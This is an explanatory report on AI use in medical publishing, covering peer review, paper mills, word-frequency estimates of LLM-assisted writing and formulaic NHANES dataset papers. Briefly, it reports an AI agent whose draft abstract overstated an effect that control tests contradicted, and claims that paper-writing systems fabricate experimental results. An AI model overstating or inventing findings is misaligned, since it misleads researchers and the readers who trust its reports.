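# AI-written papers in medical journals: how they are produced, why they are hard to detect, and why applicants need publications

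## What is a medical paper for, and at which points does AI enter?

A medical paper is an article in which doctors or researchers report a study, a patient or an argument to the rest of their profession through a journal. Doctors rely on papers when they choose treatments, and expert panels draw on them when they write clinical guidelines. Papers also help their authors' careers, because hospitals, universities and training programmes count publications when they select and promote people. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Since then, fluent scientific prose has taken little effort to produce, and journals have received growing numbers of manuscripts that add little to medicine or report work nobody did. Many other authors use the same tools for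 ordinary tasks such as correcting their English.

### From submission to PubMed

Authors send a finished manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor looks at it first and may reject it without sending it to reviewers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, allows this in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*. Under the same recommendations, editors may disregard reviewers' advice, may reject an article they have already accepted if doubts arise about its integrity, and should reject unwanted manuscripts quickly so that the authors can submit elsewhere. Because the recommendations also make submissions confidential, editors at the next journal normally don't know that another has already rejected the manuscript.

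Software now does part of this first check. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes AIRA, a system the publisher Frontiers uses to run 60 checks on language, images, ethics statements and other features before any reviewer sees the text. In 2024, Frontiers' research integrity team made more than half of the publisher's rejections.

If the manuscript passes this stage, the editor invites outside experts to review it, and two or three usually agree. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, which received an average of 2.39 human reviews each. The human reviewers' first verdict was rejection in 73% of cases. Reviewers judge the written account and rarely see patient records or raw data, so a competently invented study can get past them. AI can enter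 at this stage too, since a reviewer can paste a manuscript into a chatbot and ask for an opinion. ICMJE tells reviewers to get the journal's permission first, because uploading a manuscript may breach confidentiality.

Once a journal has published the paper, databases list it. The most important one in medicine is PubMed, a free search engine run by the US National Library of Medicine, with more than 38 million records. Its curated core, MEDLINE, covers about 5,600 journals, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *How do MEDLINE, PubMed and PubMed Central (PMC) Differ?*. The publishing-software company Inera explains that an advisory committee reviews the quality of a journal's content before MEDLINE accepts it. But an article in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles, gets a basic PubMed record even if its journal is not in MEDLINE, according to a library guide from Ohio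 State University. So "indexed in PubMed" on a CV does not show that the committee approved the journal.

Authors can also bypass the queue by posting a preprint, a manuscript put on a public server before any peer review. Medicine's server is medRxiv. Because preprint servers screen submissions only lightly, growth in output shows up there early. At arXiv, the server for physics, mathematics and computer science, monthly submissions rose from roughly 9,900 in September 2016 to roughly 40,400 in September 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 028*. The server's managers blamed AI for the increase and capped each submitter at two submissions a month.

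When a published paper turns out to be wrong, the journal can correct or retract it. A correction repairs an error that leaves the main findings standing. In a retraction, the journal publishes a notice that readers should not rely on the paper, and normally leaves the article online with a mark across it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes the changes. COPE now recommends retraction when editors cannot verify who wrote a paper, and treats undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that justifies retraction. If an inquiry will take several months, the journal should meanwhile publish an expression of concern, which warns readers that the paper is in doubt. Andrew Grey, a researcher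 in Auckland who has exposed many faulty papers, told Retraction Watch that a retraction notice can take many months to appear even after the journal has decided to retract.

### Who pays

Under the older model, libraries buy subscriptions and authors publish for free. Open-access journals let everyone read for free and charge the authors instead, commonly from several hundred to several thousand dollars per article. The author's university or research grant often covers the fee. These publishers usually collect nothing for manuscripts they reject, even though checking them takes staff time, so their income rises with the number of papers they accept. Predatory journals are an extreme case of this model. According to the ICMJE, they accept almost everything, charge for it, and claim a peer review that never happens.

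Reviewers work unpaid under both models, and many academic editors are paid little or nothing. They do the work out of professional duty, mostly on top of a clinical or university job. When submissions rise, they have to do the extra reading.

### Cheap papers and expensive ones

The effort a paper takes depends a lot on its type. A letter to the editor is a few hundred words long, usually comments on a recent article, and needs no data. A case report describes one or a few real patients and needs their consent, but no statistics. A narrative review summarises the literature on a topic, and its author chooses freely what to include.

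A systematic review follows a strict procedure. Researchers fix a question in advance, search several databases with stated search terms, screen every record, and extract the results of the studies that qualify, often pooling them statistically. Done properly, this takes a team months. An analysis of a public dataset uses data that somebody else collected. The most popular one in medicine is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which government staff interview and examine thousands of people and record hundreds of variables. Anyone can download the files immediately. A clinical trial is among the most expensive kinds of study. Researchers must obtain ethics approval, register the trial, recruit patients, assign them to treatments and follow them, perhaps for years, before they have a result to write up.

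Papers that need no clinical work suit bulk production, because an LLM can process text and downloadable data but cannot recruit patients. Dataset papers are also quick to produce, since the same program can be rerun with a different pair of variables. Someone who tests 100 exposures against 20 diseases makes 2,000 comparisons, and at the conventional 5% threshold about 100 of them will look statistically significant by chance even if no real links exist. Mainous suspects that some groups work through NHANES in this way, and describes authors who add a biological explanation afterwards.

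康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Taiwanese summary of a report by the news site MedPage Today, reports that researchers can easily produce meaningless papers with ChatGPT or Claude, especially systematic reviews. An LLM can also write a case report in seconds from a doctor's notes, and can write one just as well about a patient who doesn't exist.

### A scale of AI use

In *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), the STM Association, which represents scholarly publishers, lists nine ways authors use AI. They range from polishing language to presenting AI output as original research data, and include drafting, translating, making illustrations or graphs, tidying data and code, and finding references. The list covers only manuscript preparation, so it omits the use of AI to analyse data. This is a large omission in medicine, where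 the analysis is often a paper's whole contribution. The table below includes data analysis.

| Use of AI | Example | What journals generally do |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and style | An author asks an LLM to smooth a clumsy paragraph | Allow it, often without disclosure |
| Translating | A doctor writes in Korean and an LLM turns the draft into English | Allow it with disclosure |
| Drafting | An LLM writes the discussion section from the author's notes | Allow it with disclosure; the authors answer for every word |
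| Running the analysis | An LLM screens the literature, or writes and runs the statistical code | Allow it if the authors describe what they did and check it |
| Inventing data | An LLM produces patients or measurements that the authors present as real | Forbid it |

Journals disagree mainly about the top row. According to Saver's *Classifying AI use in writing for publication*, most require authors to disclose AI use except for basic spelling and grammar. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, part of a section added in January 2026, makes no such exception and asks authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. A chatbot cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and hiding AI use may in some circumstances be misconduct.

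Two papers from autumn 2026 declare very different uses of AI. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used Claude, an LLM from Anthropic, only to check grammar and refine phrasing in selected passages. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that assess plaque in the coronary arteries, used a custom AI agent built on several LLMs to search the literature, select studies from 1,415 records, check numbers against the sources and draft text. Without such statements, outsiders can hardly tell how much AI contributed to a paper. Monnerat (2026) notes in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* that the method behind a recent statistical estimate of AI use cannot distinguish a grammar fix from a ghostwritten discussion section.

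### What AI agents can do alone

An AI agent is a program in which an LLM plans a task and carries out the steps itself, such as searching the web, writing code, running it and reading the output. By late 2026 agents can take a study that needs only a computer from question to finished manuscript. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a commercial coding agent a broad hint to study societal problems with open data, and reported five consecutive runs, discarding none. Each run produced a complete paper in 6.5 to 11.7 hours on a laptop, with no research advice from a person. A second AI model criticised the candidate questions, and a third re-ran each study, reviewed the draft and sent it back for revision.

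The reviewing model reproduced the numbers in every draft, but it objected to claims. In one run, control tests with scrambled data had given effects as large as those from the real data, yet the abstract still presented the effect until the reviewer objected. Two other AI reviewers, who saw only the final papers, placed them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, with good marks for correctness and low ones for novelty. AI reviewers are an uncertain measure of quality, and none of the five papers was medical. But the agent needed only a question and some public data, which is also what an NHANES paper needs. Left to choose, it used the same set of satellite data for four of the five papers.

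*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes, builds and tests machine-learning models for medical tasks such as reading images, then writes the paper. Ten experts compared the system's manuscripts with human ones without knowing which was which, and rated the system's close to papers from MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, AI agents designed three psychology studies with human participants, analysed the results and drafted the manuscripts. People launched and monitored the experiments and picked the final versions of the figures.

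AI-written papers based on hospital data still need human involvement. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that prepared and ran a genetic study of hypertension on a hospital's records and drafted the full manuscript, which the team then had to review before any publication. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts*, summarises a test of a platform that turns a dataset into a paper. The platform was reliable on simple analyses but needed human intervention as the data grew more complex. The best general models do not yet match professionals at every task, though a formulaic dataset paper requires much less than that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models tasks from its own daily work,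 and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### Paper mills, and some terms to keep apart

A paper mill is a business that sells manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to customers. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, date the first reports of mills to the 2010s, and COPE's *Systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2021) discussed authorship for sale a year before ChatGPT came out. Mills probably used to rely on templates of ready-made sentences, changing only the specialist terms. Scancar and colleagues also describe doctored or recycled images, and manuscripts that mills send to several journals at once until one accepts. An LLM can produce text faster than a writer filling in a template, and can vary the wording each time. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention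 Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI warns that mills can now generate fake manuscripts ready for submission. Some mills don't need to fake anything and instead sell worthless papers based on real NHANES data, as Mainous notes. Estimates of how many papers mills produce differ a good deal.

The term "AI paper" is often used for four quite different things. In an AI-assisted paper, an LLM did some of the writing or editing. Such a paper can be good or bad, and may report an excellent clinical trial. In an AI-generated paper, AI produced most of the text, and perhaps the analysis, with little human work. A formulaic paper fills in a fixed template, typically one exposure against one disease in a public dataset. Its data are real, but it teaches doctors little or nothing. A fabricated paper reports patients, measurements or experiments that never existed.

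One paper can fit several of these descriptions, and none of them implies another. A paper mill could fabricate a paper without AI in 2015, and a student can still fill in a template by hand. An editor who rejected every manuscript with traces of an LLM would reject a surgeon who had used one only to polish her English, and would miss a fabricated study written by a person.

With AI agents, an author can also publish a fabricated paper without meaning to deceive, by submitting the agent's manuscript unchecked. Khan (2026), in *Prompt-to-Paper*, claims that existing paper-writing systems frequently make up experimental results instead of running the experiments, though Khan was introducing a rival system and had reason to be harsh.

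## How many medical papers are now written with AI help?

So few authors declare their use of AI that nobody can count AI-assisted papers from the declarations. *Lexical Diffusion*, an analysis of one ophthalmology journal, found declared AI writing help in 28 of 633 research articles (4.4%) between January 2024 and May 2026. It also cites a study across several disciplines that found only 76 declarations in about 75,000 papers. Confusion about the rules is part of the reason. In an Oxford University Press survey of about 2,600 researchers, released in September 2026, just under three-quarters saw a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Nearly half of the journal authors surveyed did not acknowledge the full extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use,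 OUP survey reveals* (2026).

Researchers have therefore examined the language of the papers. LLMs use certain words more often than human writers do, so those words become more common across the literature when many authors use LLMs. Researchers can estimate from the size of the increase how many papers were written or edited with an LLM, without identifying which ones.

### Counting excess words

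During the COVID pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected in normal years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, using 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each of 26,657 words, they estimated how many 2024 abstracts would have contained it if the trend of 2021 and 2022 had continued, and compared this with the actual number.

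Marker words are words whose frequency rose abnormally after LLMs came into use. In 2024 abstracts, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected and "underscores" almost 14 times, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. Earlier jumps in medical vocabulary reflected what papers were about, such as "zika" in 2017 and "coronavirus" and "lockdown" during the pandemic. Nearly all the marker words of 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of the 379 style words on the researchers' list were verbs.

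A single marker word gives a minimum. If "potential" appears in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and nothing else made the word more common, then at least 5.2% of abstracts went through an LLM. Kobak and colleagues got a higher minimum by counting the abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of ten common words gave 13.4% and a separate group of 291 rare words gave 13.6%, so they settled on 13.5% for 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

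The true share must have been higher, because the count misses abstracts that went through an LLM without picking up any of the chosen words. It also misses LLM-processed abstracts that would have contained one of those words anyway, which happens often with common words.

### From a minimum to an estimate

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tried to close this gap by studying whole papers instead of abstracts. They used the same list of 379 marker words on 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, published between 2017 and 2025, all with an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion.

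For each word, they calculated the share of papers that contained it at least once. They then fitted a straight line to the shares from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. The line gives *p*, the share of papers that would have contained the word if nobody had used an LLM. The observed share is *q*.

In December 2025, half of abstracts contained the word "these" (*q* = 0.50), while the line predicted a third (*p* = 0.33). The older method would take the gap of 17 points as the minimum share of abstracts written with LLM help. But about 33 of every 100 abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so an LLM could not make a visible difference there. Of the other 67, 17 gained the word. If LLM use is equally common in both groups, the minimum is 17 out of 67, or 25%.

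The general formula follows from a simple mixture. Let *u* be the share of papers written with LLM help and *m* the share of those papers that contain the word. Then

q = (1 − u) × p + u × m

and therefore

u = (q − p) / (m − p)

Nobody can observe *m*, because nobody knows which papers had help. It cannot be larger than 1, though. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

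usage ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

This is still a minimum, but it comes close to the true value when *m* is close to 1, meaning that almost every LLM-assisted paper contains the word. No single word is that common, so the researchers again used groups and counted papers with at least one word from the group. The result depends heavily on which words are in the group. With the 200 rarest markers, the formula gives only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, because many LLM-edited abstracts contain none of them. Adding more common words brings *m* closer to 1 but also raises *p*. If nearly every human-written paper already contains a word from the group, very few papers are left in which LLM use could be detected, and a tiny error in the trend line becomes a large error in the result. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore discarded every group that gave a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and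 took the highest value among the rest. Nearly all papers contain at least one word from that group, so they treat the result as an estimate rather than a minimum.

They tested the procedure on simulated data with 100,000 texts a year and a known share of LLM use, and its estimates were always within two percentage points of the true share. Kobak told the Chinese reporter 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, that he still suspected a mistake when he first saw the results for real papers, and accepted them only after repeated checks.

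### What they found

By this method, 52% of papers from 2024 and 77% of papers from 2025 show signs of LLM help. For December 2025 alone, the figure is 89%. The table gives the estimated percentage for each part of a paper. Longer sections offer more chances to use an LLM, so the last column compares random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025, 255-word passage |
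|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9 | 31 | 53 | 68 | 67 |
| Introduction | 11 | 34 | 50 | 63 | 59 |
| Methods | 11 | 29 | 46 | 54 | 32 |
| Results | 11 | 30 | 47 | 58 | 46 |
| Discussion | 14 | 43 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| Whole paper | 19 | 52 | 77 | 89 | 40 |

Passages from the Discussion, where authors interpret their findings in free prose, show signs of LLM help about twice as often as passages from the Methods, which are full of fixed technical phrases. Although 89% of papers show a trace somewhere, the estimate for a random passage is only 40%, so many authors evidently use an LLM for only some parts of a paper.

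The estimated share of papers written with AI help in 2025 was 85% for those whose first author worked in South Korea, 82% for China, 80% for Taiwan, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others. Some of the country figures are probably too low, because Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed group of words for these comparisons, which gives 68% for the whole collection in 2025 instead of 77%.

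The figures for English-speaking countries are also the least certain. In 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, 92% of their papers already contained at least one word from the group, and by 2025 the share was 96%, so there was little room for an increase. Based on these rounded numbers, raising the trend line by one point would cut the 37% to about 25%, but would change the 72% for other countries by only about two points. Native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting the words that LLMs overuse, as Kobak and colleagues noted about their own similar results. Editing could therefore explain part of the difference between the two groups of countries.

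### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

Two changes in method explain most of the difference between the 13.5% and 52% estimates for 2024. The new formula gives 31% when applied to abstracts. Searching full papers, where an LLM may have been used in any section, accounts for the rest. The two sets of papers are not identical, but the comparison shows that little of the difference comes from authors' behaviour. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) used the simple gap between observed and expected frequencies and estimated only 12% for 2024, even with full texts.

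Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, counted how often 228 marker words occurred in each of 7.3 million articles from four large publishers, across all disciplines. His estimate of the share written with AI help rises from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this too low, because Siler's calculation assumes that the rates of marker words in human and LLM writing never overlap, when they do.

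*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method. Researchers who use this method have an LLM produce scientific text, measure its word frequencies, and calculate what mixture of human and LLM text would produce the frequencies in real papers. This gives the unknown *m* directly, but the answer depends on which model they use and what they ask it to do. Two studies of this type examined the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

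Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten surveys, which give an independent comparison. In four surveys from 2023, between 20% and 27% of researchers used LLMs for tasks such as refining, summarising or writing text, close to the 19% of papers estimated for that year. Results from the following winter and spring vary more widely. In one survey, 8% of 226 medical researchers used an LLM for writing, compared with 43% in a general sample of 816. By mid-2025 the publisher Wiley found that 71% used AI for writing help, not far below the estimated 77% of papers, but its sample was small, at 341 to 557 people depending on the question.

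The agreement between the surveys and the word method is reassuring but weaker than it looks. Surveys count people, while the word method counts papers, and a paper with six authors needs only one who uses an LLM. Researchers may also under-report their use. Both could make the survey figures lower than the word-method figures. Publication delays could have the opposite effect, since a paper published in 2025 may date from 2024, when fewer people used the tools. Usage records are consistent with the surveys. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed the messages of 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. These scientists had chosen to sign up, so the study can't show how common AI use is among scientists in general.

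### How well does the method hold up?

All of these word-count estimates depend on *p*, the frequency the words would have had without LLMs, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. The simulation by Holzwarth and colleagues tested only the arithmetic, because they gave the estimator the true human frequencies instead of having it predict them from a trend line.

People may be learning to write like chatbots. Someone who often reads "crucial" in abstracts may start to use it unaided, and the method would count this as LLM use. If 40% of human-written abstracts now contained "these" instead of the predicted 33%, the minimum share of LLM-assisted abstracts estimated from that word would fall from 25% to 17%. Some evidence suggests that people have picked up LLM vocabulary in speech. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such imitation to have a smaller and slower effect than direct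 editing, which is plausible, but their data cannot separate the two.

The most serious challenge to the Holzwarth estimator comes from astronomy. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) ran it on the full texts of astronomy papers with a list of 38 marker words and got 47% for 2025. They then ran it on ten neutral words that LLMs should not favor, such as "galaxy" and "temperature", and got 51%. This happened because papers had become longer, with the median rising from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The estimator's trend line evidently did not account for this growth.

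This result can't be applied to medicine unchanged, since Saad and Ting used a different word list and a different literature. But the simulation could not have revealed the problem, because it represented each text only as a row of yes-or-no entries for 500 words, with no length. The last column of the table is a better defence because it uses passages fixed at 255 words, which still give 67% for abstracts and 68% for Discussions in December 2025. A paper with an LLM-assisted abstract is an AI-assisted paper, so if the trend line is right, about two-thirds is a reasonable minimum for the end of 2025, and a little over half for the whole year. The 89% estimate is less secure than these minimums.

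Saad and Ting also built an estimator. They counted the marker words in each of 207,111 papers relative to its length, and used 392 papers whose authors had declared LLM use to learn what assisted writing looks like. They estimated that 54% of papers from 2025 and 87% from the first half of 2026 had LLM help. The 2025 figure assumes that human use of marker words kept rising at its earlier pace. If it stopped rising in 2020, the figure is about 80%. None of the variations they tried gave a figure below 36%. So a method that allows for length, applied to another field, still finds LLM help in about half of 2025 papers.

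Other errors push the estimates down. Once "delve" became notorious in 2024, authors began to avoid it, and its frequency fell back towards normal while "underscore" kept rising. Other words that chatbots favour, such as "advancement", started to decline in late 2024, possibly because authors told the chatbots to avoid clichés, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025). Saad and Ting estimate that assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 and only 1.5 times by 2026. Newer models may also favour different words, which a list drawn up from 2024 papers will miss. Estimates that rely on the old list will therefore show AI use levelling off or falling when it has only become harder to detect.

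The sample Holzwarth and colleagues used could skew their estimate either way. They started with 7.1 million open-access articles and kept those in English with the four standard sections, which excludes most letters, narrative reviews and case reports, among the easiest papers to write with a chatbot. But open-access publishers may have more AI-assisted papers than medicine as a whole. For 2024 abstracts, Kobak and colleagues found a minimum of about 20% in the journals of MDPI and Frontiers, two large open-access publishers, and 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. It's hard to say which effect is larger. AI use in Korean papers is probably not far behind that in English ones. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives minimums of 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026. These come from the simple gap, so they are comparable to the 13.5% for English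 abstracts, not to the higher estimates.

### Corrected grammar or a ghostwritten paper?

As Monnerat noted, the word method does not distinguish light editing from ghostwriting. Gray told 王 that this makes it hard for journals to filter out poor AI-generated work, because all text edited or written by an LLM looks alike. Siler found articles ranging from those with faint traces of LLM use to those mostly or entirely generated by an LLM.

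The limited evidence suggests that light use is much more common than heavy use. In a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Saad and Ting read every declaration of LLM use in the astronomy papers they studied, and almost all of them mentioned grammar, clarity or language editing. People who had an LLM write the whole paper are presumably less willing to declare it, so the declarations understate heavy use.

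In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She (2026) ran papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that examines a text passage by passage. In 2025, 12.4% of the papers contained at least one passage that Pangram classified as AI-written, and 6 papers out of 5,077 appeared to be AI-written throughout. None of those six disclosed AI use. Pangram classified all 1,000 papers from 2021 as human-written, which suggests few false alarms, although the reliability of such detectors is a separate question. Several of the 13 journals are highly selective, so the share is probably higher elsewhere. The 12.4% is compatible with the 77% figure because it counts only papers with a passage that still reads as machine-written, while the 77% includes papers with any statistical trace of AI help.

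Many authors benefit from help with language. Most indexed medical research appears in English, and researchers who work in other languages often have to pay for translation and editing before a journal will consider their manuscript. An LLM does much of this at almost no cost. The effect is visible in word counts. In 2022, 79% of papers from countries without an English-speaking majority contained at least one word from Holzwarth's group, compared with 92% from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the shares were 95% and 96%. In a *Science* study of three large preprint servers, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that LLMs lowered barriers for authors who are not native English speakers, and that people who used them produced more manuscripts.

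Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, looked for signs that LLM-assisted papers are worse than others. They sorted 69,209 health informatics papers with a classifier trained to recognise abstracts that an LLM had rewritten. The LLM-assisted papers more often had first authors outside English-speaking countries. They also cited more references, appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, and received about as many citations as the rest over equal periods after publication. Citations and impact factors are poor measures of quality, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and a longer reference list can be padding. If editors rejected manuscripts for their marker words, authors outside English-speaking countries would suffer most.

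Editors are also losing a way to judge papers. Readers have traditionally taken complex, polished language as a sign of good research, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that it is becoming unreliable.

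## Which kinds of papers have multiplied, and how are they produced?

Two kinds of medical paper have multiplied since 2022: simple analyses of public datasets, and letters to the editor. Reviews need no clinical work either, but there is less evidence that AI has caused a surge in them.

### One exposure, one disease

Someone writing a formulaic paper can choose from many exposures in NHANES, such as blood measurements and diet scores, and pair them with many diseases. Survey staff aim to recruit about 10,000 new participants for each two-year round, and the 2021–2023 round has more than 700 variables. Free packages for the programming languages R and Python download the files and put them into a standard form.

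The author picks two variables, such as vitamin D and depression, and runs a logistic regression, a standard way to compare the odds of a disease between groups. If 20 of 100 people with low vitamin D have depression, their odds are 20 to 80. If 10 of 100 other people have it, their odds are 10 to 90, and the odds ratio between the groups is 2.25. The author usually repeats the calculation several times, adjusting first for age and sex, then also for factors such as education and smoking. Each run gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. If the p-value stays below 0.05 in every run, the author puts the results into a fixed set of tables and writes a few paragraphs on why the link might make biological sense. An LLM can write both the code and the paragraphs.

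These papers have such similar titles that Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) could find them by title alone for *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*. They searched for "NHANES" together with "association" or "correlation" and "cross-sectional" or "population", and after removing papers that didn't fit, they had 341 from 147 journals. About 4 a year came out from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Authors based in China wrote 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and 292 of the 316 from 2021 onwards.

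Some researchers seem to have chosen which variables to pair in order to produce another paper. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, appeared in one paper as a possible cause of gum disease and in another as a possible result of people's health habits, so in principle an author can get a second paper by swapping the supposed cause and effect. One research group wrote two papers on body shape, one linking it to calcium deposits in the aorta and the other to cognitive impairment. The group submitted them to different journals at the same time, and both papers were accepted.

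The search was narrow, so its count of 341 formulaic NHANES papers is certainly too low. The number of PubMed records that mention the survey rose from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024, but these include sound research.

Publishers see more of the growth than readers do. Mainous reports that Frontiers journals received 56 NHANES manuscripts in January 2023 and 286 in November 2024. *Frontiers in Medicine* rejected 60 NHANES manuscripts in 2024. Its editorial office rejected 53 of these, 46 over integrity concerns. In 19 cases, the only ground was evidence that a paper mill had produced the manuscript.

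### Why the template produces false findings

An author who tests 50 exposures against 20 diseases runs 1,000 tests. Even if none of the links exists, about 50 will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, and the author can write up those without mentioning the rest.

In practice some links are real. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are, and the survey is large enough to detect 80 of them. Of the 900 pairs with no link, 5%, or 45, will appear significant by chance, so 45 of the author's 125 significant results (36%) are false. If only 20 links are real and the survey detects 16, then 49 of the 65 significant results (75%) are false. A reader of any one paper cannot tell which case applies, because the paper reports only one of the tests.

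Statisticians deal with this by making the test stricter as the number of tests grows. A common method, which takes its name from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those that pass. It works as follows:

1. List the p-values of all the tests from smallest to largest and number them.
2. Multiply each p-value by the total number of tests and divide it by its place in the list.
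3. If a later place in the list gives a lower result, use the lower one.
4. Keep only the findings whose corrected value is still below 0.05.

Suchak and colleagues applied a stricter version to depression, the disease with the most papers in their collection. There were 28, all but four from 2023 or 2024, and each proposed a different link or a variation on one. No author had corrected for the other tests. The stricter version, known as Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows for tests that are related to each other, as health measurements often are. It multiplies every result by a further 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28, which comes to about 3.93. Four of the 28 links show the effect:

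| Proposed link with depression | Published p | Place in list | Calculation | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 13 | 0.002 × 28/13 × 3.93 | 0.017 |
| Weight-adjusted waist index | 0.008 | 15 | 0.008 × 28/15 × 3.93 | 0.059 |
| Non-HDL cholesterol | 0.023 | 19 | 0.023 × 28/19 × 3.93 | 0.133 |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 28 | 0.044 × 28/28 × 3.93 | 0.173 |

After correction, 13 of the 28 links remained significant. All 28 would have survived the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because even the weakest has a p-value of 0.044. But these are only the links that reached print, and authors rarely publish tests that failed. The factor of 3.93 has the same effect as assuming about 110 tests instead of 28, which seems modest for a survey with hundreds of variables. Suchak and colleagues did not think it possible to establish how many hypotheses researchers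 could have tested.

Correction also deals only with chance. A link can be statistically solid without being causal, because NHANES examines each participant once and people differ in many ways. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D in the blood to depression. A count of papers would favour the link three to one, even though the fourth, a more thorough analysis of the same survey, found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and for whether people could reliably afford food. Poverty can presumably lead to both low vitamin D and depression.

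An author can also run more tests with the same variables by changing which years of the survey to use. NHANES ran ten two-year rounds from 1999 to 2018, which give 55 unbroken stretches of years. A link that is not significant in one stretch may be significant in another. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a number calculated from an ordinary blood count. Four used all the available years, and the other 10 left some out without justifying it. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020.

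There can be innocent reasons for this, such as some rounds lacking a variable the authors wanted to adjust for. But the papers don't explain the choice, so nobody can tell whether the authors picked the years before or after seeing the results.

### The same finding, published again

A redundant paper repeats an association that someone has already published from the same data, and presents it as new. Maupin and colleagues looked for such papers among NHANES publications from January 2021 to July 2025. They listed 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, matched them against titles by computer, and inspected the titles and abstracts of the matches. Two papers counted as redundant if they tested the same exposure against the same outcome in the same national population, even if one used slightly different survey years or age limits.

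They found 411 papers on 156 pairs. The link between the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle, and chronic kidney disease appeared six times in a single year. One paper on each pair had to be the first, so about 255 of the 411 were repeats. The annual number of these papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while NHANES papers as a whole only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. Some of this growth could be fashion. The American Heart Association introduced one popular exposure, a heart-health score called Life's Essential 8, only in 2022.

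Teams often submitted papers on the same pair at nearly the same time, so some of them probably didn't know about each other. Other teams submitted after an earlier paper had come out. Editors seem not to have checked even their own archives, since in 67 cases a journal published a paper on a pair it had already covered. Of these cases, 29 were in *Frontiers in Nutrition*. Five journals published 44% of the redundant papers.

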